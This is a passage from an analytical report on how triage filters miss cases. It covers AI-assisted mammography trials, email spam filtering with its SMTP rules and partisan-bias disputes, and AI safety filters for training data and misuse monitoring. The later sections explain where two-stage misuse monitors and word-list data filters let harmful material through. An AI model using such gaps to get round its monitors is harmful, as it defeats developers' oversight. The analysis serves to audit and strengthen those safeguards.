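| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 21 and 19 | 55 and 48 | 37 and 38 (adjusted) |
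| Change in number of readings | −44.2% | −63.6% | None, because radiologists read every exam |

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

The AI system in MASAI, Transpara, scores each exam from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of exams get each score. One radiologist read each exam scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on exams scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to look at the marks only after reading the exam. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

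Over the following two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Gommers and colleagues aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so they narrowly met that aim. News reports of a 12% reduction match the trial's numbers, but the data also fit an increase of up to 18%.

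The evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers is stronger. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues calculate sensitivity by dividing these numbers by the total cancers known in each group after two years, which gives 80.5% (338 of 420) with AI and 73.8% (262 of 355) without it.

The AI group had 65 more diagnosed cancers than the control group, though random allocation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard reading, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the gap probably reflects cancers in the control group that were still undiagnosed after two years. If the control group also had 420 cancers, standard reading found only 62% of them.

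Some of those hidden cancers may never cause harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some would never become dangerous. Detections of these cancers rose from 45 to 68 with AI. But detections of invasive cancers also rose, from 217 to 270, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer.

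At least one radiologist read every exam in MASAI, so the trial does not show what happens when AI removes exams from human reading. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

### AITIC: exams that nobody reads

The Spanish researchers used the same version of Transpara, but their AI strategy counted exams with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. At the same time, every exam went through standard double reading without AI, so a woman with a low score could still be recalled.

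According to OncoDaily's summary of the trial, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, 19,917 of the 31,301 exams had low scores. The AI strategy needed 22,768 readings instead of 62,602 and found 228 cancers instead of 198. It also recalled about 220 more women, roughly seven for each extra cancer.

The abstract describes the recall rate as "not noninferior", which is easy to misread. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative increase of up to 5%. The actual increase was 14.8%, with a 95% interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. Even the low end of that interval is above the limit, so the AI strategy failed this test. Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Cordoba*, a trial registry entry, states the hypothesis that AI would cut the workload by more than half without worsening detection or recalls. The trial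 supported the claims about workload and detection but not about recalls.

### What a paired design can count

AITIC is a paired trial, which means that each woman's exam went through both strategies. The 252 cancers that at least one strategy found divide as follows:

| | Standard reading found it | Standard reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy found it | 174 | 54 |
| AI strategy missed it | 24 | Unknown |

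Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were in the low-risk group. If the hospital had used the AI strategy alone, nobody would have read those 11 exams. These missed cancers could be counted because, in the paired design, radiologists also read the exams the AI rejected, which amounts to auditing all the rejects instead of a random sample.

The 11 cancers are 5.6% of the 198 that standard reading found. Elusion was therefore at least one cancer in about 1,800 unread exams. Most of the 11 were subtle, and ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that for ten of them (91%), only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer.

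Nine of the 11 known cancers the triage missed were on tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. Based on the workload figures, about 9,150 of the unread exams were tomosynthesis and 10,760 were ordinary mammograms. The triage missed about one known cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis exams and one per 5,400 unread mammograms. These rates are based on very few cancers. Radiologists may also see more on tomosynthesis, in which case standard reading would reveal more of the AI's mistakes on those exams.

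ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares the 11 cancers missed with AI to the 54 missed without it. This leaves out 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed even though two radiologists read the exams. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy. However, the AI strategy found only 10.1% more invasive cancers, compared with 35% more in situ cancers, which are generally less dangerous.

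The unknown cell in the table is the number of cancers that both strategies missed. If they missed cancers independently, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of 198 × 228 / 174, or about 259 cancers, of which both would have missed only seven. At the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control group, however, about 55 of 31,301 women would be diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Some of those tumours would be new, and the AI strategy may have caught others early, but the number of shared misses could easily be well above seven.

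Following the Spanish women for two years would help fill in the unknown cell, but it would not show which strategy leads to fewer interval cancers. Doctors could recall a woman if either strategy flagged her exam, so both strategies had missed any visible cancer that remained. OncoDaily notes that the researchers could not assess interval cancers as an outcome in this design.

In a randomised trial, each woman gets only one strategy, so the interval cancers in each group include everything that strategy missed. However, researchers cannot identify the particular cancers that triage missed, whereas the AITIC researchers could identify all 11. A randomised trial also has to be very large because interval cancers are rare. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to test for a 20% increase. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a three-year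 programme with nearly 700,000 women, which could give a much more precise answer if researchers follow them up for interval cancers.

None of the three studies combines random allocation, unread exams and follow-up. MASAI randomly allocated participants and followed them up, but radiologists read every exam. AITIC left some exams unread but cannot compare interval cancers. It therefore remains uncertain how leaving low-risk exams unread affects interval cancers.

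### Triage and AI marks have opposite effects

Removing exams cannot by itself increase the number of cancers found. The AITIC strategy found more because the AI also helped radiologists to read the remaining exams. The trial's numbers allow a rough separation:

1. Standard reading found 198 cancers.
2. If the hospital had only removed the low-risk exams, it would have lost 11 and found 187, or 6.0 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3.
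3. Among the exams that radiologists did read, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading had missed, and missed 13 that standard reading had found. This adds 41 and brings the total to 228.

The AI marks may not account for all 41. Two readings of the same exam often differ even without AI, and removing low-risk exams from the queue may have made radiologists more willing to call something cancer (the prevalence effect). But the 11 losses come from triage alone, and a hospital could avoid them by keeping the AI marks and reading every exam.

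The gains and losses also came from different types of exam. In ordinary mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about 28 of the 30 extra cancers. In tomosynthesis, where triage lost nine cancers, detection hardly changed. A hospital that uses only tomosynthesis therefore has little reason to expect the 15% improvement reported for the whole trial.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes a simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues of triage without AI marks. They took tomosynthesis exams that radiologists had already read and removed those with the lowest Transpara scores, using a cut-off chosen to exclude about half. Cancer detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate fell from 3.6% to 2.8%.

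*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) studies the reverse case, AI marks without triage, at the hospital in Córdoba that later ran AITIC. It compares screening before and after radiologists began using AI support. Sossavi and colleagues give the detection rates as 9.00 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.83 before. The women screened in the two periods may have differed in other ways, so the AI may not explain the whole increase.

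AI marks do not always help. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports on an American study in which one radiologist read each mammogram and AI assistance did not significantly change detection or recalls.

Sossavi and colleagues also pooled several triage studies and found about the same detection rate as with double reading (ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.07). This average provides little evidence about the safety of removing exams, because the pool includes early results from MASAI, where radiologists read every exam, and simulations in which the AI could also recall women automatically. A trial with four randomly assigned groups (standard reading, triage alone, marks alone, and both) would separate the effects of triage and marks.

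### Cancers that the AI scored as low risk

Retrospective studies can test triage on far more cancers than AITIC. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran Vara, the AI system used in PRAIM, on 1,017,208 exams from Norway's screening programme. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 women had interval cancers. The table shows how many of these cancers were among the exams with the lowest scores. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the number of exams per screen-detected cancer among only the exams that each row adds to the row above.

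| Share of exams left unread | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Exams per screen-detected cancer in the added slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) | 2,370 |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) | 1,090 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) | 460 |

By this measure, the first half of the exams is very safe to leave unread, but the risk rises quickly after that. Going from 80% to 90% unread would miss one cancer for every 460 additional exams left unread, about 50 times the rate in the first half. A programme that considers one missed cancer as bad as 1,000 unnecessary exams should stop at around 80%.

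If the AI had left 70% of exams unread, only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found would have been missed, but the unread exams would also have included 625 of the interval cancers, more than a third. Two radiologists had already read those exams without finding these 625 cancers, so Hovda and colleagues estimate that leaving the exams unread would lower overall sensitivity only from 76.7% to 75.3%. But both the radiologists and the AI missed the 625 cancers, and a paired trial cannot count such shared misses at the time of screening.

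Many of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed were dangerous. Among interval cancers in exams the AI scored in the lowest 70%, 38.9% were of the highest grade and 18.8% were triple negative, an aggressive type. Among interval cancers in the most suspicious 3% of exams, the figures were 25.4% and 7.3%. Hovda and colleagues think the cancers missed by both grow fast, so many may have been too small to see at screening.

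Retrospective reviews give some support to this explanation. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier exams for 46 interval cancers. AI had scored 19 of these as low risk, and the radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 12 of the 19. The other seven were not all obvious mistakes, because a faint sign is easier to see when one knows that a cancer developed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that AI rated 51.4% of the potentially missed cancers as high risk, compared with 14.6% of those with no visible abnormality. AI can therefore flag many cancers that radiologists may have missed, but it gave lower scores to about half of them.

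Some cancers with low AI scores look suspicious to radiologists. Of the 107 screen-detected cancers in the Norwegian low-risk group, 12 had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* describes a unit where AI missed eight of 91 cancers, and both readers had flagged seven of those eight. In AITIC, by contrast, both readers had noticed only one of the 11 cancers. A programme should therefore check how its AI performs on its own machines before leaving any exams unread.

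Newer software may miss fewer cancers. MASAI and AITIC both used version 1.7 of Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the AUC for screen-detected cancers rose from 0.949 with that version to 0.976 with version 2.1. With interval cancers included, it rose from 0.908 to 0.928, so interval cancers remained harder to detect with the newer version too. A Norwegian tomosynthesis study that Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* estimated that triage could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

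### Alerts on exams that radiologists have cleared

The alerts in PRAIM reverse the usual order of triage. The radiologist decides first, and the AI then checks exams that the radiologist has cleared. If it classifies one as highly suspicious, it sends an alert, and the radiologist can change or keep the decision. The AI cannot remove a case at this step, so the only harm from a mistaken alert is lost time and perhaps an unnecessary recall.

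In the AI group of 260,739 women, the system rated 3,959 exams as suspicious enough for an alert. It showed an alert for the 2,233 that a radiologist had cleared, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts. After further discussion, they recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers, about 12% of all cancers in the group.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because two radiologists read each exam and one might have flagged a cancer that the other missed. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

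Even so, alerts are an efficient way to look for misses, leading to one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. A random sample of 2,233 cleared exams would include only about four women with an interval cancer at the Norwegian rate of 1.8 per 1,000. Unlike a random sample, alerts cannot be used to estimate the total number of misses, because they cover only exams that the AI rates as suspicious.

For the same reason, alerts cannot correct the AI's own misses, which only a radiologist who reads the exam can catch. In the Norwegian data, alerts for the most suspicious 3% of exams would have flagged none of the 107 screen-detected cancers in the lowest 70% of scores.

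Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams with a "normal" tag, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, where radiologists did not use the AI software for their reports, they found 25 among 107,164 exams that the AI would have tagged, or one in about 4,300. Radiologists may have searched tagged exams less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on exams with neither a tag nor an alert, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag "may exploit automation bias". But the cancer counts are small, and radiologists recalled slightly more women with tagged exams in the AI group than in the control group, which simple inattention would not explain.

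Radiologists also chose which exams to read with AI, which makes every comparison in PRAIM less certain. Some read the tagged exams in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, so harder cases were more common in the control group. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. The earlier table shows a larger difference, 6.7 against 5.7, because those rates are statistically adjusted for the radiologists and the AI's tag. The adjustment held up in several checks, but it cannot replace random allocation.

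Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in these exams would have been missed, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts. As in AITIC, a pipeline that removes exams can find more cancers overall. However, the calculation includes only cancers that radiologists found, and those they missed in exams tagged "normal" will appear only in the follow-up.

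In France, human experts have long reread mammograms that the first radiologist considers normal. This second reading can find up to 9% of cancers, according to *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*.

A different kind of test can find cancers that neither a second radiologist nor an AI would detect on a mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes Sweden's ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI selected 1,315 women at high risk from among those with clear mammograms. The researchers compared women who had an MRI scan with women who did not. Over 27 months, they counted interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. There were 4.8 such cases per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it.

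This outcome is broader than interval cancers because it also counts slow-growing tumours that the next screening finds late. If the groups were of similar size, the rates correspond to only about 20 cases in total, so the exact benefit is uncertain. The trial included only women the AI considered at high risk, so it did not count cancers among women with a clear mammogram and a low AI score.

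## Records from deployed filters: email, AI training data and misuse monitoring

Screening programmes learn about many missed cancers within two years because the tumours grow. When a spam filter throws out a wanted email, there is no similar sign of the mistake, because the recipient does not know that anyone wrote and the sender may take the silence for a lack of interest. AI developers face a similar problem with the filters that clean their training data and monitor for misuse. The chance of discovering a mistake depends largely on what happens to the cases a filter does not pass on.

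### Refusal, spam folder and silent discard

Email travels between servers under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a standard more than forty years old. Klensin (2025), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, a revision of the standard, describes the exchange:

1. The sending server connects and names the sender and the recipient.
2. It transmits the message.
3. The receiving server answers with a code. The code 250 means that it accepts the message, and 550 means that it refuses.

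The receiving server can also refuse a message before it arrives. Once the server accepts a message, it becomes responsible for delivering it or reporting that it could not.

If a spam filter acts before that moment, the server can refuse the message. The sending server still has the message and receives the refusal, so it can notify the sender, who can phone instead or write from another address. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, recommend that servers also return detailed status codes, which help senders find out exactly why a message failed. The reason may be unrelated to the content. For example, a server may refuse all mail from a machine whose stated name does not match its network address.

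A filter that acts after the server has accepted a message can move it to a spam folder. The recipient can look for it there, but the sender cannot tell that it was filtered, because the sending server received the same code 250 as for a message in the inbox. The server could instead return the message with a failure notice, but spammers often forge the return address, so the notice may go to a stranger. Klensin advises against sending notices about hostile messages unless the notices are likely to be useful.

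The last option is to discard the message without telling anyone. The sender believes it arrived, and the recipient can't find it in a spam folder. The sender can't conclude anything from a missing delivery receipt either, because few mail systems support requests for one, according to Klensin and Murchison.

### What the standard says about discarding mail

The SMTP standard (Klensin) covers silent discarding in a passage on unwanted, unsolicited and "attack" messages. Its starting principle is that a server should deliver every message it can, whatever the content, and refuse or return the rest. Klensin concedes that this may no longer be practical, because many operators receive far more unwanted bulk mail than wanted mail.

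The standard therefore allows silent discarding, but Klensin calls it "extremely dangerous" and warns that misuse could undermine confidence in email. Klensin advises operators to consider it only if they have "very high confidence" that a message is seriously fraudulent, poses a significant risk or is otherwise inappropriate. The current standard, from 2008, contains nearly the same passage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, has sent the revision for publication. When the IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications* last listed the revision's status, it was waiting for another document that it cites.

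Refusing a message requires much less confidence than discarding it. A site may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to it, though Klensin asks for restraint. The difference is reasonable, because a sender whose message is wrongly refused can usually try again, while a wrongly discarded message may be lost to both sender and recipient. In terms of the earlier cost threshold, a miss does more harm when nobody can notice it, so the filter should be surer before it discards a message.

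The rule's phrase "otherwise inappropriate" could cover almost anything, and outsiders cannot check how confident an operator was about messages that left no trace.

### What a catch rate leaves out

Google (2022) told the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Gmail's filters stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and block nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. About half of email is spam, so an unfiltered inbox would be hard to use.

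The 99.9% figure measures how much bad mail Gmail stops, not how much wanted mail it loses. Ten million blocked messages a minute is 14.4 billion a day. Even if only one in 100,000 of those were wanted, Gmail would lose 144,000 wanted messages a day.

A spam filter's real error rate is difficult to measure because only the recipients know which mail they wanted. Google's filters learn from users who mark a message as spam or show that they want a sender's mail. But these reports mostly concern spam that reached the inbox, where users can see it and report it with a click. Users who never open the spam folder can't report a job offer that the filter put there by mistake. Counting the corrections therefore underestimates how much wanted mail the filter loses, which is another case of verification bias.

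A direct measurement would require asking a random sample of users to judge a random sample of their rejected mail, including any messages that the server refused or discarded. An experiment on political email used fictitious recipients, so it did not require users' judgments.

### Campaign email in 2020

For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) created 102 accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for email from both main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 messages between July and November 2020.

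They left 22 accounts untouched on each service. Gmail put 67.6% of Republican messages in the spam folder but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook put 95.8% of Democratic messages there and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic messages. Outlook sent a larger share of each party's subscribed mail to spam than Gmail did, although the public argument has mostly been about Gmail's treatment of Republicans.

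In the other accounts, Iqbal and colleagues imitated user actions, with four accounts per service for each action. The table gives the results for Gmail.

| What happened in the Gmail accounts | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Researchers moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Researchers moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

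Gmail's spam rates fell sharply when the researchers rescued messages from the spam folder, and the drop began after the first round. Only reading the messages made almost no difference. On Outlook, rescuing messages lowered the spam rates by only 5 to 8 points, and Yahoo's rates also changed little. A Gmail user who checks the spam folder can therefore recover a message and also improve the filter, but an Outlook user in 2020 would have had to keep rescuing mail from the same senders.

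The party difference could exist because the two parties write different kinds of email. Iqbal and colleagues tested this by comparing messages with similar features, such as length, number of links and use of capitals, and separately, messages on similar topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

Google raised the serious objection that the experiment left out some of the signals its filters use most, including the sender's network address and domain, and whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail. Iqbal and colleagues had assumed that network addresses mattered little because most campaigns sent their mail through large marketing companies. They also could not see how many real users had marked the same messages as spam. Google also complained that 34 accounts are few compared with 1.5 billion users, but this objection is weaker because the untouched accounts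 on each service gave very consistent results.

The experiment does not measure the share of wanted mail that the filters send to spam. Signing up is some evidence that a person wants a campaign's messages, but Google points out that people also mark mail as spam because they did not know they had subscribed or because it arrives too often. The recipients were invented and had no preferences about mail, so no confirmatory check could establish which of the filter's decisions were wrong. Iqbal and colleagues found no reason to believe that any of the companies intended to influence voters.

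### Complaints and their outcomes

Republican committees used the experiment to argue that Google had made an illegal contribution to Democratic campaigns. The commissioners rejected the complaint by six votes to none (FEC, *MUR #7991*). The legal analysis in the FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023) accepted as credible Google's account that it applied the filter neutrally and for a commercial purpose. Because the question was about Google's motives, the commissioners did not have to work out how much wanted mail Gmail had lost.

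The Republican National Committee also sued, alleging that Google had diverted its messages to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. In the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), three federal appeal judges upheld the dismissal of the case, partly because filtering is a service to Gmail's users and the committee did not claim to be one. The judges also thought that a duty of care towards senders might discourage useful spam filtering. The sender had noticed a possible loss but had no claim, and a recipient with a better claim might never have known that a message was missing.

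In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, warned Google's parent company that filters may be unfair or deceptive if they keep people from receiving speech they expect (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). Ferguson threatened a possible investigation but made no finding. He cited news reports and public comments but no measured error rates. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

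The reports concerned WinRed, a platform that Republican campaigns use to collect donations. One possible nonpolitical explanation involves spam traps, which are addresses that no real person uses and that companies maintain to track spam. Mail sent to them suggests that the sender gathered addresses carelessly. One such company told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that WinRed's messages hit its traps far more often than messages from ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. A filter that relied on this signal could reject more Republican mail without considering its politics. It could still reject legitimate mail, because a sender that writes to spam traps may also have subscribers who want its messages.

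Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports on a later study of the cost by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell. A consulting firm alerted Google on 30 June 2025 that Gmail was treating WinRed messages as spam, and Google stopped using a popular blacklist on 15 September. Between those dates, first-time donations through WinRed were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, compared with 83% during an earlier period on Outlook alone. Ellis and Powell estimated the total loss at 142,126 donations worth $117 million.

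That is about $820 per missing donation, which is a lot for a first gift, so the estimate may include money that these donors would have given later. Any other cause of a fall in donations during those months could also inflate it. Whatever the true loss, even a large, organised sender with a professional consultant waited 11 weeks after reporting the problem for Google to drop the blacklist. A fundraising platform can also compare thousands of donations with its usual income, while someone who sends one job application and hears nothing has no such baseline.

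A year after the FTC letter, Google announced a new programme that will let registered campaigns and committees reach personal Gmail inboxes as verified senders if they pass identity checks (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). The programme is due to start on 8 September 2026. Verified senders must keep their spam rate below 0.3%. A campaign that sends 100,000 messages in a 14-day period would break the rule if recipients marked more than 300 of them as spam.

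This moves the judgement from before delivery to after it. If Google admits a campaign that people dislike, they see the messages and can complain. In the meantime they receive more unwanted mail, and the complaint rate will understate their annoyance if many delete messages without reporting them. Other senders of wanted mail, such as small charities or employers, do not benefit from the programme.

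### Whether an unopened spam folder is a check

A spam folder allows a confirmatory check, but the check happens only if the recipient opens the folder and recognises the message in time. Gmail deletes messages from the spam folder after 30 days. Suppose a fifth of recipients look before then and recognise four-fifths of the wanted mail they find. Between them, recipients would recover 16% of the wanted messages in their spam folders and lose the other 84%. Even a recovered message may be found too late to be useful, such as an interview invitation read the day after the interview.

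Two effects described earlier make it harder to find wanted messages in a spam folder. Such messages are rare there, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. People also know the filter's verdict before they start looking. Ferguson cites a report that Gmail marked some messages containing WinRed links with a red banner calling them potentially suspicious or unsafe. A recipient who opened such a message would not judge it independently, just as radiologists who saw a wrong "normal" label on an X-ray did not judge the X-ray independently.

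First-time donations fell by three-quarters, which suggests that recipients retrieved few of the WinRed messages from their spam folders. First-time donors are perhaps the least likely people to search there, because they were not expecting to give. A regular donor, or someone waiting for a password reset, has more reason to look.

A spam folder is therefore a fairly good check for mail that the recipient expects, but for messages from strangers it works only if the recipient looks through it routinely. A weekly summary of rejected senders and subjects would help recipients more than a folder they have to remember to check, though they would soon stop reading a summary with hundreds of entries.

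### A word list in front of a classifier

Developers of language models also filter the enormous collections of documents their models learn from, because some documents contain knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats before training so that the model would never learn their contents. They wanted this protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and whose use the developer cannot monitor.

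Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a good classifier is expensive, so they put a cheap triage stage in front of it:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant subjects. These terms form a blocklist.
2. A program searches every training document for the terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the training data and nothing else examines it.
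3. If it finds two or more, the document goes to a trained classifier called ModernBERT, which estimates from the whole text how likely the document is to be unsafe.
4. The pipeline removes documents that score above a threshold and keeps the others.

In this pipeline, the true cases are the harmful documents, and the rejected cases are the documents that the word list does not send to the classifier. The term "rejected" can mislead because these documents enter the training data, whereas an email filter keeps rejected messages from their readers.

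O'Brien and colleagues used both stages only for the annealing data, a smaller set of high-quality and specialised text that the model sees at the end of training. For every 10,000 annealing documents, their percentages give these counts:

| Result | Documents |
|---|---|
| Too few listed terms, kept without review | 9,064 |
| Sent to the classifier and kept | 440 |
| Sent to the classifier and removed | 496 |

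The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents it received. The word list alone would have removed those 440 too, probably including a good deal of ordinary biology. For the main training data, which was ten times as large, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total. They preferred to remove too much rather than miss harmful text.

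A harmful document with fewer than two listed terms goes into the training data without reaching the classifier, which might have identified it easily.

Even a very low elusion could matter at this scale. Suppose the word list clears about 370 million of a collection's 400 million documents, and one in 100,000 of those cleared is harmful. The model would train on about 3,700 harmful documents. How much it would learn from them depends on what they contain and how often they repeat one another.

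The developer can measure elusion by running the classifier on a random sample of the documents that the word list cleared. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier examined roughly a twelfth to a tenth of the documents and used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Examining all of them might therefore take about a tenth as much computation as training. Examining a random 1% of the cleared documents would take around a thousandth as much, if they are similar in length to those the classifier examined. This would reveal harmful documents that the word list misses and the classifier recognises, but not those that both miss.

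O'Brien and colleagues also checked the filter less directly, by testing what the finished model knew. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that serves as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to assess each answer separately, they did no better than chance. They remained resistant to learning the material even after further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of words) of related text. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer. These results are good evidence that the filter caught most of the documents that matter for the test.

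They are weaker evidence about subjects outside the test. The word list was based on documents from the same research project as the questions. If the project's researchers overlooked a subject, the word list might miss documents about it, and the questions would not show that the model had learned it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they took the existing benchmark as their target and did not try to settle what counts as harmful knowledge.

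Other developers have published less. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how much harmful content those filters missed, or tell whether the developers measured it.

### A topic classifier in front of a reasoning model

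Some developers also monitor how people use a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which are published accounts of each model's tests and safeguards, describe a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether their content belongs to a category that OpenAI restricts.

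The topic classifier picks out conversations about biology, and the reasoning model judges which of them are dangerous. Most are harmless, so the classifier will flag many questions from students and doctors. This division of labour is sensible because recognising a subject is easier than judging whether an answer would help someone do harm. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the classifier but very few misses.

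The serial rule also applies to misuse monitoring, so the monitor's overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. If the topic classifier passes 90% of harmful conversations and the reasoning model recognises 98% of those, the monitor catches 88.2%. Developers can report recall for each stage, and readers may mistake the second figure for the recall of the whole monitor.

The product is exact only if the developer tested the reasoning model on conversations that the classifier had passed on to it. The developer can get a more reliable figure by sending known harmful conversations through the complete monitor and counting how many it catches. The result still depends on how closely the test conversations resemble real misuse.

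Recall per conversation may also understate how often the monitor catches a person. Someone who attempts something harmful may need several conversations, and the developer can act after detecting one. If each conversation had an independent 11.8% chance of going undetected, all three of a person's conversations would go undetected about 0.16% of the time. But the conversations would probably be about the same subject, and a topic classifier that fails to recognise that subject may miss all three, so the chance of missing the person could stay close to 11.8%.

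### Who can notice a wrong rejection

For email, a wrong rejection keeps a wanted message out of the inbox. For the two AI filters, it means the first stage clears something harmful, so the better second stage never examines it.

| Filter's decision | Who can notice the mistake | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server refuses a message | The sender, from a failure notice | Usually soon after sending |
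| Gmail moves a message to spam | The recipient, by opening the folder | Within 30 days, or not at all |
| Mail server silently discards a message | Nobody, unless the sender asks about it another way | No fixed time |
| Word list clears a harmful document | The developer, by sampling cleared documents or testing the model | Before training with sampling, after it with tests |
| Topic classifier clears a harmful conversation | The developer, by sampling cleared conversations | When the developer takes a sample, or after harm occurs |

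When a filter loses an email, both the sender and the recipient would want to know. Refusing an email works well because it informs the sender without requiring any effort from either of them. When a filter misses a harmful document in a training set, there is no comparable person to report it. When a monitor misses misuse in a conversation, the user may know exactly what it missed but has a strong reason not to report it.

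The opposite error, blocking a harmless question, does produce complaints. A biology student whose question is blocked notices at once and may write to the company. As with spam reports, a developer who relies on feedback will therefore hear mainly about wrongly blocked questions, and may loosen the filter in response to these valid complaints without comparable information about the harmful conversations this lets through.

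Random sampling can supply that information, but it takes a lot of work because harmful conversations are rare. To support a claim that fewer than one in a million cleared conversations is harmful, a developer would have to check about three million and find none. People could not read that many, but the reasoning model could, since only cost keeps it from reading everything in normal use. This check would not reveal harmful conversations that the reasoning model itself misses, so people would still have to test the model separately on known cases.

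The time available to correct a mistake also differs. A company that discovers a gap in its monitor can change the topic classifier and apply it to the next conversation. A developer who finds harmful documents after training may have to train the model again, and if the weights are already public, retraining does not remove the copies other people have downloaded.

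## How law and regulation treat a model that only prepares a decision

A company that runs a filter has little reason to look for wrong rejections if nobody complains about them. Legal duties could give the company a reason, but many makers of triage models argue that their software only prepares a decision that a person then makes. The EU's AI Act, a European court ruling on credit scores and an American rule on radiology software treat that argument differently.

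### The exemption in Article 6(3)

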